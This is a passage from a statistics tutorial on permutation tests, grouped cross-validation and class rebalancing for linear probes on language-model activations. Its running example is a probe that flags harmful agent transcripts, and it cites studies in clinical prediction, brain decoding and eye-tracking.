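If all responses to a prompt have the same label, the team should shuffle the 400 prompt labels and give each response the label of its prompt. There are about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose 8 prompts out of 400, more than enough for a random sample of 1,000 or 10,000 shuffles. Shuffling within groups would be useless because it would leave every label unchanged.

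Exchanging labels between whole groups is easiest when the groups are the same size. If one prompt has 5 responses and another has 50, moving a harmful label from the first to the second adds 45 positives. The exchange is still valid if group size is unrelated to harm. If harmful prompts tend to have fewer responses, the team can exchange labels only among prompts with equal numbers of responses, though this allows fewer arrangements.

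In small studies, the number of possible arrangements limits how low the p-value can go. With 3 harmful and 3 harmless prompts, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below 1/20, or 0.05. Collecting 100 responses to each prompt would not change this, and neither would running 1,000 random shuffles, since about 50 of them would reproduce the real arrangement. It is simpler to run all 20 arrangements once and report the share with an AUROC at least as high as the real one.

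Refitting the probe for each arrangement doubles the smallest possible p-value when the classes have equal numbers of groups. One of the 20 arrangements reverses the real labels, so that the three harmful prompts count as harmless and the three harmless ones as harmful. A linear probe fitted to the reversed labels learns the same direction with the opposite sign and gets the same AUROC, provided that the training procedure treats the two classes alike and the folds don't change. The real arrangement therefore ties with at least one other, and the smallest p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With eight prompts in each class it is 2/12,870, which is low enough for any ordinary purpose.

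### Shuffling within groups

When a model complies with a harmful prompt on some attempts and refuses on others, the team can shuffle the labels among the responses to that prompt, which keeps the number of harmful responses per prompt fixed. If all the responses to a prompt have the same label, the shuffle leaves them unchanged.

This tests whether the probe can tell harmful responses from harmless ones to the same prompt. A probe that only recognises dangerous topics would fail the test, even if it got a high AUROC over the whole dataset. Its shuffled AUROCs would be high as well, because the shuffle keeps the differences in harm between prompts, so the null distribution can centre above 0.5. (Shuffling within data sources uses the same idea to control for shortcuts.)

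Yao and Domke (2023) prove in *Discriminative Calibration* that within-group shuffling is valid in a similar setting. They tested whether statistical software draws values from the correct probability distribution. In each simulation, they chose a true parameter value, generated data from it, and had the software draw several candidate values based on those data. They then used a classifier to distinguish the true value from the candidates. Each simulation produced a group of examples that shared the same data, and exactly one example in each group contained the true value.

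If the software is correct, the true value and the candidates come from the same distribution given the data. Each value in the batch is then equally likely to be the true one, so swapping labels within the batch does not change the joint distribution. Yao and Domke fit the classifier once, then shuffle only the labels of the held-out batches. Their proof holds for any classifier, however poor, and any number of simulations.

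A valid test gives uniform p-values when the null hypothesis is true, so 5% fall below 0.05, 10% below 0.10, and so on. Yao and Domke ran their test 1,000 times on a correct procedure, with 500 simulations each time, and got uniform p-values. They also tried a naive shuffle across batches, which gave non-uniform p-values. Such a shuffle can put three true values in one batch and none in another, which never happens in the real data.

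Kong and Li needed a different restriction because their examples had four labels. They used probes on the activations of three open-weight language models to predict whether a piece of evidence favours a causal claim, challenges it, leaves it unresolved, or concerns another question. For each of the 18 scenarios, they drew a random one-to-one remapping of the four labels and applied it to all eight prompts. Every "favours" might become "unresolved" in one scenario and "challenges" in another. Prompts in a scenario that shared a label before the remapping still share one afterwards, but a label no longer has the same meaning across scenarios. There are 24 possible remappings per scenario, and up to 24¹⁸, or about 7 × 10²⁴, across all 18.

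They refitted the probe after each of 1,000 remappings and tested it on 98 separate prompts, whose labels they did not change. Across the three models, the probes trained on the real labels had a balanced accuracy (the average share correct per class) of 0.654 to 0.659. The test prompts formed 49 pairs with identical evidence but different questions, and these probes classified both prompts correctly in 18 to 21 pairs. No remapping did as well on either measure for any model, so every p-value was 0.001. Changing only the training labels could have made the null distribution misleadingly wide, but the real results still exceeded it.

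With two labels, this method would either reverse all the labels in a group or leave them all unchanged. It suits groups with about equal numbers of both classes. If one of a prompt's 50 responses is harmful, reversing the labels would produce 49 positives.

### Swapping within pairs

Suppose the team writes 40 harmful requests, each with a matched harmless request. A restricted shuffle swaps the two labels within each pair independently with probability 1/2. With only 4 pairs, there are 16 possible arrangements, so the smallest p-value for a fixed scorer is 1/16, or about 0.06. The smallest p-value for a refitted probe is twice that, because swapping the labels in every pair and refitting gives the same AUROC.

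Ignoring the pairs makes the null distribution too wide, whereas it is too narrow when labels are constant within groups and the shuffle ignores the groups. In the real data, a topic that raises the scores of both twins adds one high-scoring positive and one high-scoring negative, and their effects largely cancel. A free shuffle often gives both twins the same label, and then their effects add up. If the ranks of twins have correlation ρ, the correct standard error is about √(1 − ρ) times the one from a free shuffle.

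With 40 positives and 40 negatives, a free shuffle gives the AUROC a standard error of 0.065. If the correlation ρ between paired scores is 0.8, the correct standard error is 0.029. A fixed scorer with an AUROC of 0.58 would then get a p-value of 0.11 from the free shuffle and 0.003 from swapping labels within pairs. A team that ignored the pairing would probably conclude that the scorer was no better than chance.

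### Shifting a time series

When labels come in long runs, a free shuffle breaks up the runs. A circular shift preserves the runs by moving the whole sequence of labels a random number of steps, with labels that fall off the end reappearing at the start.

In *Disruption of neural periodicity predicts clinical response after deep brain stimulation*, Provenza, Reddy and colleagues (2024) ran both shuffles on the same data. They studied 12 people with severe obsessive-compulsive disorder whose implanted electrodes recorded brain activity every ten minutes. A classifier used measures of the activity's daily pattern to predict whether a patient was symptomatic or had improved. The labels stayed the same for weeks or months at a time. For one measure, they estimated that 1,504 daily values from the left side of the brain held as much information as about 392 independent ones.

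They trained the classifier on all patients but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each patient. They then compared its AUROC with 10,000 free shuffles and 10,000 circular shifts of each patient's labels. One classifier used how closely the activity on the left side followed a 24-hour cycle, relative to the patient's average before treatment. Its AUROC was 0.665. None of the free shuffles beat it, but 13.3% of the circular shifts did. A better measure, based on how well earlier activity predicted later activity, had an AUROC of 0.851 and remained significant under circular shifts, with p = 0.007. (The published p-values omit the added 1, so they are 0.0 where no shuffle beat the real score.)

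Circular shifts can give a smaller p-value than free shuffles. On the right side of the brain, a measure of irregularity had an AUROC of 0.477, slightly worse than guessing. Its p-value was 0.749 with free shuffles but 0.0 with circular shifts, so none of the shifted AUROCs exceeded 0.477. This is probably because six of the 12 patients never responded to treatment. All their labelled days counted as symptomatic, so shifting their labels changed nothing, and every shift preserved the differences between patients. The classifier was useless even though it scored significantly above its null distribution, so readers need to see the distribution of shuffled scores as well as the p-value.

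A circular shift also assumes that the series behaves the same way throughout. If an agent's activations drift as its context grows and harmful steps are more common near the end, the real labels would match the drift while most shifted ones would not. The test could then be significant even if the activations reflected only elapsed time. A transcript of 200 steps also allows only 200 shifts, and if 40 consecutive steps are harmful, a shift by one step leaves 39 of them labeled harmful.

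Shuffling labels within blocks can still break up runs of the same label. In *Decoding Semi-Constrained Brain Activity from fMRI*, Schrouff, Kussé and colleagues (2012) trained classifiers to tell from brain scans whether volunteers were seeing faces, buildings or animals. In one session, each block contained nine faces, then nine buildings, then nine animals. The researchers shuffled the training labels within blocks, which kept the number of each category fixed and allowed for differences between blocks. But this shuffle broke up the runs of nine, so it didn't preserve the similarity between scans of consecutive images.

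### Groups inside groups

The 16 prompts in a small study may be variations on 4 scenarios, with 2 harmful and 2 harmless prompts in each. The team can then shuffle labels only between prompts in the same scenario, and all examples from a prompt must still share one label. There are 6 ways to choose the harmful prompts in each scenario, which leaves 6⁴ = 1,296 of the original 12,870 arrangements. If all prompts in a scenario had the same label, the team would have to shuffle labels between whole scenarios, and 2 harmful and 2 harmless scenarios allow only 6 arrangements.

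*Multi-level block permutation* describes a general method for nested groups. The method can swap whole blocks, shuffle within them, or do both at different levels. It controls false positives even when observations depend strongly on each other, but it loses some power because it allows fewer shuffles. This loss should be small in large datasets. A study with 4 scenarios can lose all its power, though, and the only remedy is to collect more.

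### Keeping groups together in the folds

Each group that the shuffle keeps together also has to stay within one cross-validation fold. Suppose the activations reveal which prompt a response answers but contain no information about harm. The team assigns its 2,000 transcripts to five folds at random, so almost every held-out response has other responses to the same prompt in the training data. A nearest-neighbour classifier copies the label of the most similar training example, which will be one of these responses. All responses to a prompt share a label, so the AUROC is about 1.00.

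A free shuffle gives responses to the same prompt unrelated labels, so the shuffled AUROCs fall to about 0.5 and the p-value is 0.001 with 1,000 shuffles, which wrongly suggests a relationship between harm and activations. If the team shuffles whole prompts instead, responses to one prompt still share a label, so the shuffled AUROCs are also about 1.00 and the p-value is close to 1. This correctly shows no evidence of a relationship, but the reported AUROC is still 1.00, which doesn't measure performance on new prompts. The test would also miss a real signal, because no AUROC could be clearly higher than shuffled AUROCs of about 1.00. The AUROC with the real labels falls to about 0.5 only if the team keeps each prompt's responses in the same fold.

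Splitting pairs between folds causes the opposite error. If every pair is split and each harmless request's most similar training example is its harmful twin, and vice versa, a nearest-neighbour classifier copies the wrong label every time and its AUROC would be 0.

When Kong and Li used cross-validation to choose the regularisation strength, each of their six folds held out three complete scenarios. Yao and Domke likewise put each batch entirely in the training set or entirely in the validation set. Kong and Li also tested a coarser grouping in a separate analysis of one model. Their scenarios covered nine types of statistical check, with two scenarios per type, and they removed both scenarios of a type from the training data before testing the probe on that type. Balanced accuracy was 0.673, compared with 0.659 when the training data included every type, so the probe's performance didn't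 depend on having trained on the same type of check.

With 8 harmful prompts, five grouped folds can't all have the same number of positives. Three folds would contain two harmful prompts each (10 positives), and the other two would contain one each (5 positives). Four folds work better because each can contain 100 prompts, 2 of them harmful.

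## Why shuffled labels do not always give an AUROC of 0.5

A probe trained on shuffled labels has nothing real to learn, but its AUROCs do not always average 0.5. In many sound pipelines they average 0.4 or less because of how cross-validation divides the classes between folds. They can also average 0.6 or 0.7 if a restricted shuffle leaves part of the label predictable.

### A model that only learns the prevalence

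Leave-one-out cross-validation holds out one transcript at a time and trains on the other 1,999. Researchers with small datasets like it because it uses almost all the data for training. Suppose the classifier ignores the activations and scores each held-out transcript as the share of harmful transcripts in the training data, as a very heavily regularised logistic regression does. The training data contains 39 harmful transcripts when the held-out one is harmful and 40 when it is harmless.

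score of a held-out positive = (n₁ − 1)/(n − 1) = 39/1,999 = 0.01951

score of a held-out negative = n₁/(n − 1) = 40/1,999 = 0.02001

The model ranks every positive below every negative, so it orders all 78,400 positive-negative pairs wrongly and its AUROC is 0. Shuffling the labels leaves the class sizes unchanged, so the AUROC is 0 on every shuffle too.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the average of the training labels reveals the held-out label exactly. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) call this leak distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*. To demonstrate it, they built a dummy predictor that outputs the negative of the training average, and it had an AUROC of 1 on random data. Ordinary models' predictions lean towards the training average, so the leak lowers their AUROC.

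### Folds with unequal shares of positives

Larger folds have the same problem if some contain more positives than others. Holding out many positives leaves fewer for training, so a prevalence-only model gives its lowest scores to the fold with the most positives. If each fold has m transcripts, its pooled AUROC, which ranks the held-out scores of all folds together, is

pooled AUROC = ½ − m × D / (2 × n₁ × n₀)

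D is the absolute difference in the number of positives between two folds, summed over all pairs of folds. If every fold has the same number of positives, D is 0 and the AUROC is 0.5. In leave-one-out, m is 1 and D is n₁ × n₀, so the AUROC is 0.

If the 40 harmful transcripts come from 8 prompts, the most even split into five grouped folds gives 10, 10, 10, 5 and 5 positives. Six pairs of folds then differ by 5 positives, so D is 30 and the AUROC is 0.5 − (400 × 30)/156,800, or 0.42. Using four folds with 10 positives each would give an AUROC of 0.5. If the team instead assigned individual transcripts to folds completely at random, the prevalence-only model would average an AUROC of about 0.42 with five folds and 0.37 with ten.

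Austin and colleagues measured the leak on random datasets of 250 to 300 examples. Their dummy predictor's AUROC fell from 1.00 with one example held out at a time to 0.55 with 100 held out. The leak was larger when the classes were imbalanced. With four examples held out, the dummy's AUROC was 0.88 when 10% of examples were positive and 0.76 when half were.

### How strongly the bias affects a real classifier

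A real classifier also uses the features. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, explain the bias by splitting a classifier's log odds into two terms:

log odds of harm = log likelihood ratio of the activations + log(training positives / training negatives)

When the activations carry a strong signal, the first term varies widely and small changes in the second term hardly affect the ranking. Without a signal, the second term affects the ranking more, especially if regularisation shrinks the first.

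In leave-one-out on the running example, the second term is 0.026 lower for a held-out positive than for a held-out negative. If noise in the activations gives the log odds a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC averages 0.49. It averages 0.43 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 0.03 if it is 0.01. (These figures assume normally distributed noise.)

In simulations with ten-fold cross-validation, Parker and colleagues found AUROCs below 0.3 on random data. They also found substantial bias in a well-known breast cancer dataset. A classifier that assigns each example to the nearest class average avoids this form of the bias because it has no prevalence term, while support vector machines are partly affected.

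Austin and colleagues found similar differences with 20 random features and leave-one-out cross-validation. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.23, while random forests and a five-nearest-neighbour classifier averaged 0.48. The AUROC for logistic regression fell from 0.48 with the weakest regularisation to 0 with the strongest.

This can mislead a team that uses the AUROC to tune its classifier. On data about side effects of cancer immunotherapy, leave-one-out favoured much weaker regularisation than a corrected version did. The best AUROC was 0.817 with leave-one-out and 0.845 with the corrected version.

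Switching from AUROC to accuracy doesn't help if the classes are balanced. With 40 positives and 40 negatives, holding out one positive leaves 39 positives and 40 negatives for training, so a model that always predicts the majority class will label the held-out transcript negative. When the team holds out a negative, the model will label it positive, so its accuracy is 0.

### Pooled and within-fold AUROC

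The within-fold AUROC compares each positive only with negatives from the same fold. The same probe scored both, so differences in prevalence between training sets can't affect the comparison. In the pooled AUROC with five equal folds, four out of five positive-negative pairs have scores from two different probes.

With free shuffling, the within-fold AUROC has a null mean of exactly 0.5. Given the number of positives in a fold, every way of placing them is equally likely, whatever labels the training transcripts have. The trained probe's scores on the fold stay the same across these placements, so its AUROC averages 0.5. This argument requires that no held-out label influences the fitting. Parker and colleagues recommend averaging the AUROC over folds because the within-fold null mean is 0.5.

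*Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (Mozaffari and Nadi, 2026) compared the two methods on eye-movement recordings, using ten folds and keeping all of a participant's recordings in the same fold. In some tasks, each participant contributed recordings to both classes, so every fold had a similar mix of classes. In others, such as telling native from non-native readers of English, all of a participant's recordings had the same label, so random folds could differ a lot in their mix.

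| Data without signal | Null mean, within-fold AUROC and balanced folds | Null mean, pooled AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, participants in both classes | 0.50–0.51 | 0.49–0.50 (unbalanced folds) |
| Simulated, one class per participant | 0.50–0.51 | 0.43–0.44 (unbalanced folds) |
| Simulated, one class per participant, imbalanced classes | 0.47–0.51 | 0.39 (unbalanced folds) |
| Native and non-native readers, shuffled labels | 0.50 | 0.41 (unbalanced folds), 0.48–0.49 (balanced folds) |

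The simulations change the metric and the folds at the same time, so they can't show which change removed the bias. The results for native and non-native readers separate the two effects. Balancing the folds raised the pooled null mean from 0.41 to between 0.48 and 0.49, and computing the AUROC within each fold removed the remaining bias.

The within-fold AUROC is undefined in a fold with no positives, and it can't be used with leave-one-out. If the team assigned its 40 positives to ten folds at random, at least one fold would have no positives about 14% of the time. With 8 harmful prompts and five random folds, this would happen about two-thirds of the time.

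The AUROC of a single fold is also noisy. For a fixed scorer with no signal, its standard error is 0.103 on a fold with 8 positives and 392 negatives, and 0.146 on one with 4 and 196. Averaging over five of the larger folds reduces the standard error to 0.046. This matches the standard error of the pooled AUROC to three decimal places, because the number of positives is the main limit in both cases.

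Computing AUROC within folds instead of pooling them increases the standard error more when both classes are small. With 40 positives and 40 negatives in ten equal folds, the standard error is 0.068 within folds and 0.065 pooled. Mozaffari and Nadi found that their pooled confidence intervals were about 10% narrower. They weighted each fold by its number of positive-negative pairs, so that a fold with one positive counted less than a fold with ten.

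### Stratified folds and rebalanced training sets

Stratified cross-validation gives every fold the same share of positives, as far as the numbers allow. In the running example, each of the five folds gets 8 positives. Parker and colleagues give the example of 30 samples, half of them positive, split into ten folds of three. Each fold must then contain more of one class than the other, and they found that even such a small mismatch can cause substantial bias.

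Austin and colleagues confirmed this on random data by holding out five examples at a time, chosen to match the overall share of positives as closely as possible. When 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the examples were positive, each set of five could match the overall share exactly, and logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.50. At 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, an exact match was impossible and the AUROCs were below 0.45.

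A team that forgets to restratify after each shuffle can get a significant result from a useless model. For example, a model that ignores the activations and predicts only the prevalence would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the real labels and an average of 0.42 on the shuffled ones. Almost no shuffle would reach 0.5, so a test with 1,000 shuffles would give a p-value of about 0.002.

For leave-one-out, Austin and colleagues propose also removing a random training example from the class opposite to the held-out one each time. In the running example, every training set would then have 39 positives and 1,959 negatives. On random data, this brought the average AUROC of logistic regression back to about 0.5. On 49 public datasets, cut down to 50 examples each, it raised the median AUROC from 0.74 to 0.81. Several of these datasets had an AUROC of 0 with ordinary leave-one-out, but none was below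 0.4 after rebalancing.

In four published analyses that Austin and colleagues repeated, the gains were much smaller, between 0.005 and 0.021. The method also discards a positive from training whenever the held-out example is negative, which is a drawback when positives are rare. Losing one of 40 hardly matters, but a team with 3 positives would lose a third of them.

Correcting the scores afterwards is riskier. Suppose the team subtracts the training prevalence from each held-out score and uses a classifier that copies the label of the nearest neighbour. On noise, this classifier gives nearly all transcripts a score of 0. The subtraction changes those zeros to −0.01951 for harmful transcripts and −0.02001 for harmless ones, so harmful transcripts rank above the harmless ones they had tied with. The leave-one-out AUROC would be about 0.98 with no signal. Austin and colleagues saw AUROCs above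 0.8 when they simulated a similar correction, and they advise against it.

### Null means above 0.5

A restricted shuffle can raise the null mean if it preserves a difference that the classifier can detect. Mozaffari and Nadi found a clear case in 271 eye-movement recordings of programmers who read one of two short programs and then answered a question about it. They tried to predict from the eye movements whether the answer was correct. A classifier that used only how widely the gaze spread over the screen had an AUROC of 0.716.

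One program was easier, with 92 of 133 answers correct compared with 32 of 138 for the other. The programs also had different shapes on the screen, so the spread of a person's gaze could be used to tell which one they were reading (AUROC 0.957). When Mozaffari and Nadi shuffled the answers within each program, which kept each program's share of correct answers the same, the AUROCs averaged 0.710. The real score had a p-value of 0.38.

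The difference in difficulty between the programs accounts for a null mean this high. Suppose a classifier uses only which program a person read, and gives all readers of the easier program the same high score and everyone else the same low score. Of the 124 × 147 pairs of one positive and one negative example, it scores the positive higher in 92 × 106 and ties in 92 × 41 + 32 × 106. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is 0.73. Shuffling labels within programs changes none of these counts, so this classifier would score 0.73 on every shuffle.

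The within-fold AUROC can't fix this, because each fold contains readers of both programs. The null mean was 0.71 for both metrics. Mozaffari and Nadi therefore compared correct and incorrect answers only within the same program and fold, and the AUROC fell to 0.490.

A safety team would also see a high mean AUROC after shuffling labels within prompts, if the activations revealed the prompt. In this case the high mean comes from the design of the shuffle, and the p-value is still valid.

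Comparing such a result with 0.5 can be misleading. In another task, Mozaffari and Nadi predicted how well people had understood a text, and shuffled each person's labels among the passages that person had read. A classifier based on average fixation time and eye-movement length had an AUROC of 0.587, but 99% of the shuffles did at least as well, so the score was not evidence of a signal even though it was above 0.5.

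### A study with permuted AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.45

Sbei, Eltanani and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning and Metabolomics to Characterize Warburg-Like Metabolic Subtypes*, trained classifiers on 32 samples of human retinal cells, eight from each of four growth conditions. They divided the samples at random into ten folds and shuffled the labels 100 times for five of the classifiers. The AUROCs were between 0.79 and 0.88 with the real labels and between 0.41 and 0.45 with shuffled labels.

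Sbei and colleagues take the drop as evidence that the real results are not due to chance. But the permuted AUROCs are also too far below 0.5 to be due to chance. When one condition is compared with the other three, a fixed scorer's AUROC has a standard error of 0.12 on a single shuffle, so the mean of 100 shuffles should usually be within about 0.025 of 0.5.

Unequal folds are the most likely cause. Each condition has only eight samples, so it is missing from at least two of the ten folds. Even with no more than one sample of each condition per fold, a model that learned only each condition's share of the training data would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.34. Classifiers that also respond to noise in the features would score between 0.34 and 0.5.

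Sbei and colleagues also report that a logistic regression with a very strong penalty had an AUROC of 0.421 with ten folds and exactly 0.000 with leave-one-out. They suggest that logistic regression could not capture non-linear relationships, but that would lead to an AUROC of about 0.5. A prevalence-only model gets an AUROC of 0 with leave-one-out, though it should also misclassify every sample, and the logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.25.

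The way they summarised the shuffles may have lowered the figures further. The permuted AUROCs are values for zero correlation between the shuffled and real labels. Most random shuffles correlate slightly with the real labels, positively or negatively, which gives a classifier something to learn. At zero correlation, the shuffled classes have nearly the same average over the whole dataset. If one class happens to average higher in the training data, it must average lower in the held-out data, so the classifier ranks the held-out samples the wrong way round.

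Restratifying after each shuffle, into eight folds with one sample from each condition, would show whether the unequal folds shifted the null mean. If the mean returned to 0.5, they did. This would not by itself validate the real AUROCs. Sbei and colleagues chose 11 metabolites by how well they separated the conditions, apparently before cross-validation and using all 32 samples. Unless they repeated that selection for every shuffle, the AUROCs from shuffled labels don't include its effect.

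### Reading a result against its own null

A team should compare its AUROC with the AUROCs that the same pipeline produces on shuffled labels. Suppose a pooled analysis gives 0.53, and the shuffled runs average 0.42 with a standard deviation of 0.05. The result is 2.2 standard deviations above the shuffled mean, although it would look like chance if compared with 0.5. When Mozaffari and Nadi compared each AUROC with its own null distribution, the choice between pooled and within-fold AUROC hardly mattered. Of 116 combinations of task and classifier, 61 were significant with each metric.

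It is better for the team to recompute its real AUROC within folds than to add the missing 0.08 to it. The bias shrinks as the signal grows, so it may have barely lowered the score of a probe with a pooled AUROC of 0.80.

A report should give the mean and standard deviation of the shuffled AUROCs along with the p-value. With a standard deviation of 0.046, 100 shuffles are enough to estimate the mean to within about 0.01, which will reveal most of these problems. The pattern in these values usually suggests the cause.

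| Mean of the shuffled AUROCs | Likely cause | What to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 pooled, 0.5 within folds | Folds have different shares of positives | Stratify exactly, or report the within-fold AUROC |
| Below 0.5 within folds, after swapping labels within pairs | The two members of a pair are in different folds | Keep each pair in one fold |
| Above 0.5 only with a restricted shuffle | The activations reveal the group, or groups are split between folds | Compare examples within groups, and keep groups together |
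| Above 0.5 within folds with a free shuffle | Held-out labels reach the probe | Find the leak |

Sometimes the null mean is 0.5 and the real AUROC is far below it. Mozaffari and Nadi tried to distinguish expert from novice programmers among 65 participants, and one classifier had an AUROC of 0.259. The shuffled AUROCs averaged about 0.5, and only 0.7% of them were that low. A small dataset whose classes have nearly equal averages can produce such a low AUROC, for the same reason as the zero-correlation shuffles. Mozaffari and Nadi looked for a specific cause, found none, and drew no conclusion from the result.

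## Balancing the training data by subsampling

When a dataset has 49 harmless transcripts for every harmful one, a team can check whether the imbalance produced a probe's high AUROC by discarding most of the harmless training transcripts and training a new probe. The class ratio in the training data usually has little effect on how a linear probe ranks transcripts, so the new probe can still have a high AUROC whatever it has learned.

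### The algorithm

With five stratified folds, each training set has 32 harmful and 1,568 harmless transcripts.

1. Set one fold aside and leave it unchanged.
2. From the other four folds, keep all 32 harmful transcripts and draw 32 harmless ones at random.
3. Fit the probe on these 64 transcripts, including any scaling or feature selection.
4. Score all 400 held-out transcripts.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new random draws, then move on to the next fold.
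6. Average over the draws.

The team balances only the training data, since balancing the held-out fold is a separate decision. In a permutation test, the team must draw new subsamples each time after shuffling the labels.

Each draw uses about 2% of the available harmless transcripts. About 64% of them have been in at least one training set after 50 draws, and about 87% after 100.

The average in step 6 can mean two things. If the team computes an AUROC for each draw and averages the AUROCs, the result describes a single probe trained on 64 transcripts. If the team averages the 50 scores for each transcript and then computes one AUROC, the result describes a committee of 50 probes, together trained on most of the data. The committee usually does better, so a report should say which average it gives.

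### Class weighting and oversampling

Class weighting keeps every transcript but multiplies the training loss of each harmful one by 49, so that both classes have the same total influence. Random oversampling adds copies of the harmful transcripts until the classes are equal. Loffredo, Pastore and colleagues (2024), in *Restoring balance*, point out that copying every positive equally often is equivalent to weighting the loss. SMOTE, a popular alternative, creates synthetic positives by interpolating between real ones. (Copies and synthetic examples must stay out of the held-out fold.)

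| Method | Harmful transcripts in training | Harmless transcripts in training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No balancing | 32 | 1,568 |
| Balanced subsampling | 32 | 32 |
| Class weighting | 32, each with weight 49 | 1,568 |
| Random oversampling | 49 copies of each of the 32 | 1,568 |
| SMOTE | 32 real and 1,536 synthetic | 1,568 |

Balanced subsampling is the only method in the table that discards data. None of the methods adds real harmful transcripts, which the team lacks.

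A language model can also write new positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked it for more. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUROC of their five best probes by 0.026 on average, about as much as doubling the real ones. Performance got worse when they multiplied the positives by 10 or 20, and they suggest the probes had begun to overfit to the style of the generated emails.

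### Why the ranking barely changes

Logistic regression, a common way to train a linear probe, models the log odds of harm as

log odds = a + w·x

where a is the intercept, w the weights and x the activations. Suppose the team keeps every harmful transcript but keeps each harmless one with probability b, regardless of its content. Among transcripts with the same activations, the odds of harm are then 1/b times what they were, so

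log odds after subsampling = a − ln b + w·x

In the running example, b is 32/1,568, or 1/49, so the intercept rises by ln 49, about 3.9, while the weights stay the same. Adding 3.9 to every score doesn't change the order of the transcripts, so it doesn't change the AUROC.

This argument compares the probes the team would get with unlimited data. It also assumes that the model is well specified, meaning the log odds are a linear function of the activations. If the true relationship is curved, the best linear approximation depends on where most of the training data lie, which subsampling changes.

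Subsampling also complicates regularisation. With 4,096 activation values and only 1,600 training transcripts, a linear probe can usually separate the two classes perfectly, so the penalty on large weights helps determine the solution. In the many implementations that sum the loss over training examples, cutting the training set from 1,600 to 64 makes the same penalty 25 times as strong relative to the data. A team that doesn't retune the penalty therefore changes both the training data and the effective strength of regularisation.

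Loffredo and colleagues studied support vector machines, linear classifiers that separate the classes with as wide a gap as possible. They derived formulas for performance when there are many features and many examples, assuming both classes have the same covariance. Imbalance affected the intercept most, which sets the classifier's threshold. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold and was fairly insensitive to imbalance, but balanced accuracy does, and it was highest when the classes were the same size.

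In their calculations, AUROC peaked at an unequal class ratio, so equal classes need not give the best AUROC. But they held the number of negatives fixed and varied the number of positives, so the total amount of data changed along with the ratio. The peak therefore doesn't show that an unequal ratio is better in itself.

### What the discarded transcripts were worth

A smaller training set makes the estimated weights noisier, which lowers the AUROC on new transcripts. The effect is easy to calculate for the simple probe that scores transcripts by the difference between the class averages. Suppose it uses d independent features with variance 1, and the true class averages are a squared distance D apart. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives in the training data, normally distributed features give

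AUROC ≈ Φ( D / √[2(D + d/n₁ + d/n₀)] )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The terms d/n₁ and d/n₀ are the noise in the two class averages. The class ratio has no other effect on this probe, because both averages count equally however many transcripts they contain.

With d = 4,096 and D = 14.3, training on all the data gives an AUROC of 0.80. The next table shows the results when the team keeps fewer negatives.

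| Harmless transcripts kept | Harmful transcripts kept | AUROC on new transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,568 | 32 | 0.80 |
| 512 | 32 | 0.80 |
| 128 | 32 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 32 | 0.73 |

Full balancing lowers the AUROC by 0.07, even though the signal in the activations is the same. Keeping four negatives for every positive avoids most of the loss. The loss is also much smaller when the probe has few features. With 10 features and enough signal for an AUROC of 0.80, balancing lowers it only to 0.78.

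Averaging the scores of probes trained on different balanced subsamples recovers most of the information lost by subsampling. With 4,096 features, averaging the scores of 50 such probes brings the AUROC back to 0.80, while the individual probes have an average AUROC of 0.73.

### Probabilities after balancing

Balancing has a much larger effect on the probabilities. The probe has learned from data in which half the transcripts are harmful, so it overestimates the risk when only 2% are. Since subsampling multiplied the odds by 1/b, the team can undo it by multiplying them by b. If s is the balanced probe's score, the corrected probability is

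p = b·s / (b·s − s + 1)

| Score from the balanced probe | Corrected probability of harm |
| --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 0.67 |

A transcript with a score of 0.90 is more likely to be harmless than harmful, and one with a score of 0.50 is no more likely to be harmful than the average transcript. The correction preserves the order of a probe's scores, so the probe's AUROC stays the same. The correction assumes that the balanced scores are accurate for a population with equal classes. A probe fitted to 64 transcripts with thousands of features is likely to be overconfident even on such a population, and the correction doesn't fix that.

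Most of the evidence on this problem comes from medicine, where doctors use the predicted risk itself. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE with logistic regression. According to the summary in the review *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), all three methods made the models strongly overestimate the probability of the rare class, and none raised the AUROC. They improved the balance between catching positives and avoiding false alarms, but only as much as moving the threshold did.

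The review also describes a comparison of 1,566 prediction models on four health databases, in which random oversampling and undersampling generally didn't raise the AUROC, and they led to overestimated risks. *Tipping the Balance* (2026), which re-examines published clinical prediction tasks, also advises against routine rebalancing when the goal is accurate probabilities.

The size of the error depends on how rare the positives are. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) measures it for two kinds of decision-tree ensemble on five public datasets, using the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. On a dataset with 70 negatives per positive, undersampling raised this gap from 0.008 to 0.395. The paper attributes the increase largely to training sets that were too small. But the changed class ratio could explain much of it, because a model that learned only the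 class ratio from balanced data would predict 0.5 for every example when the true rate was 0.014, a gap of 0.486.

Recalibration, which fits a new mapping from scores to probabilities, reduced the gap by up to 66% in these experiments and lowered the AUROC by only 0.002. The correction formula worked for undersampling but not for SMOTE, because interpolation changes both the number of positives and their features, and multiplying the odds by a constant can't undo that. However, *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* cites simulations with machine-learning models in which recalibration could not always repair the damage.

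Balancing changes what the probe's scores mean, which matters if a team acts on every transcript scoring above 0.50, but not if it only ranks transcripts for human review. After balancing, a score of 0.50 corresponds to a 2% chance of harm, so the probe will flag many more transcripts than before at that threshold. People can mistake the extra detections for a better probe, when lowering the original probe's threshold would have had much the same effect.

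### Experiments on probes and safety classifiers

Tyagi and Heimersheim compared training on all the negatives with training on equal numbers of each class. They trained probes to detect spam from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, with 1,750 negatives, and dishonest answers from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, with 340 negatives. They repeated each comparison with 10 random seeds and averaged the results over the five probe designs that had the highest AUROC with 1 to 10 positives. They also tested the spam probes, which were trained on emails, on text messages.

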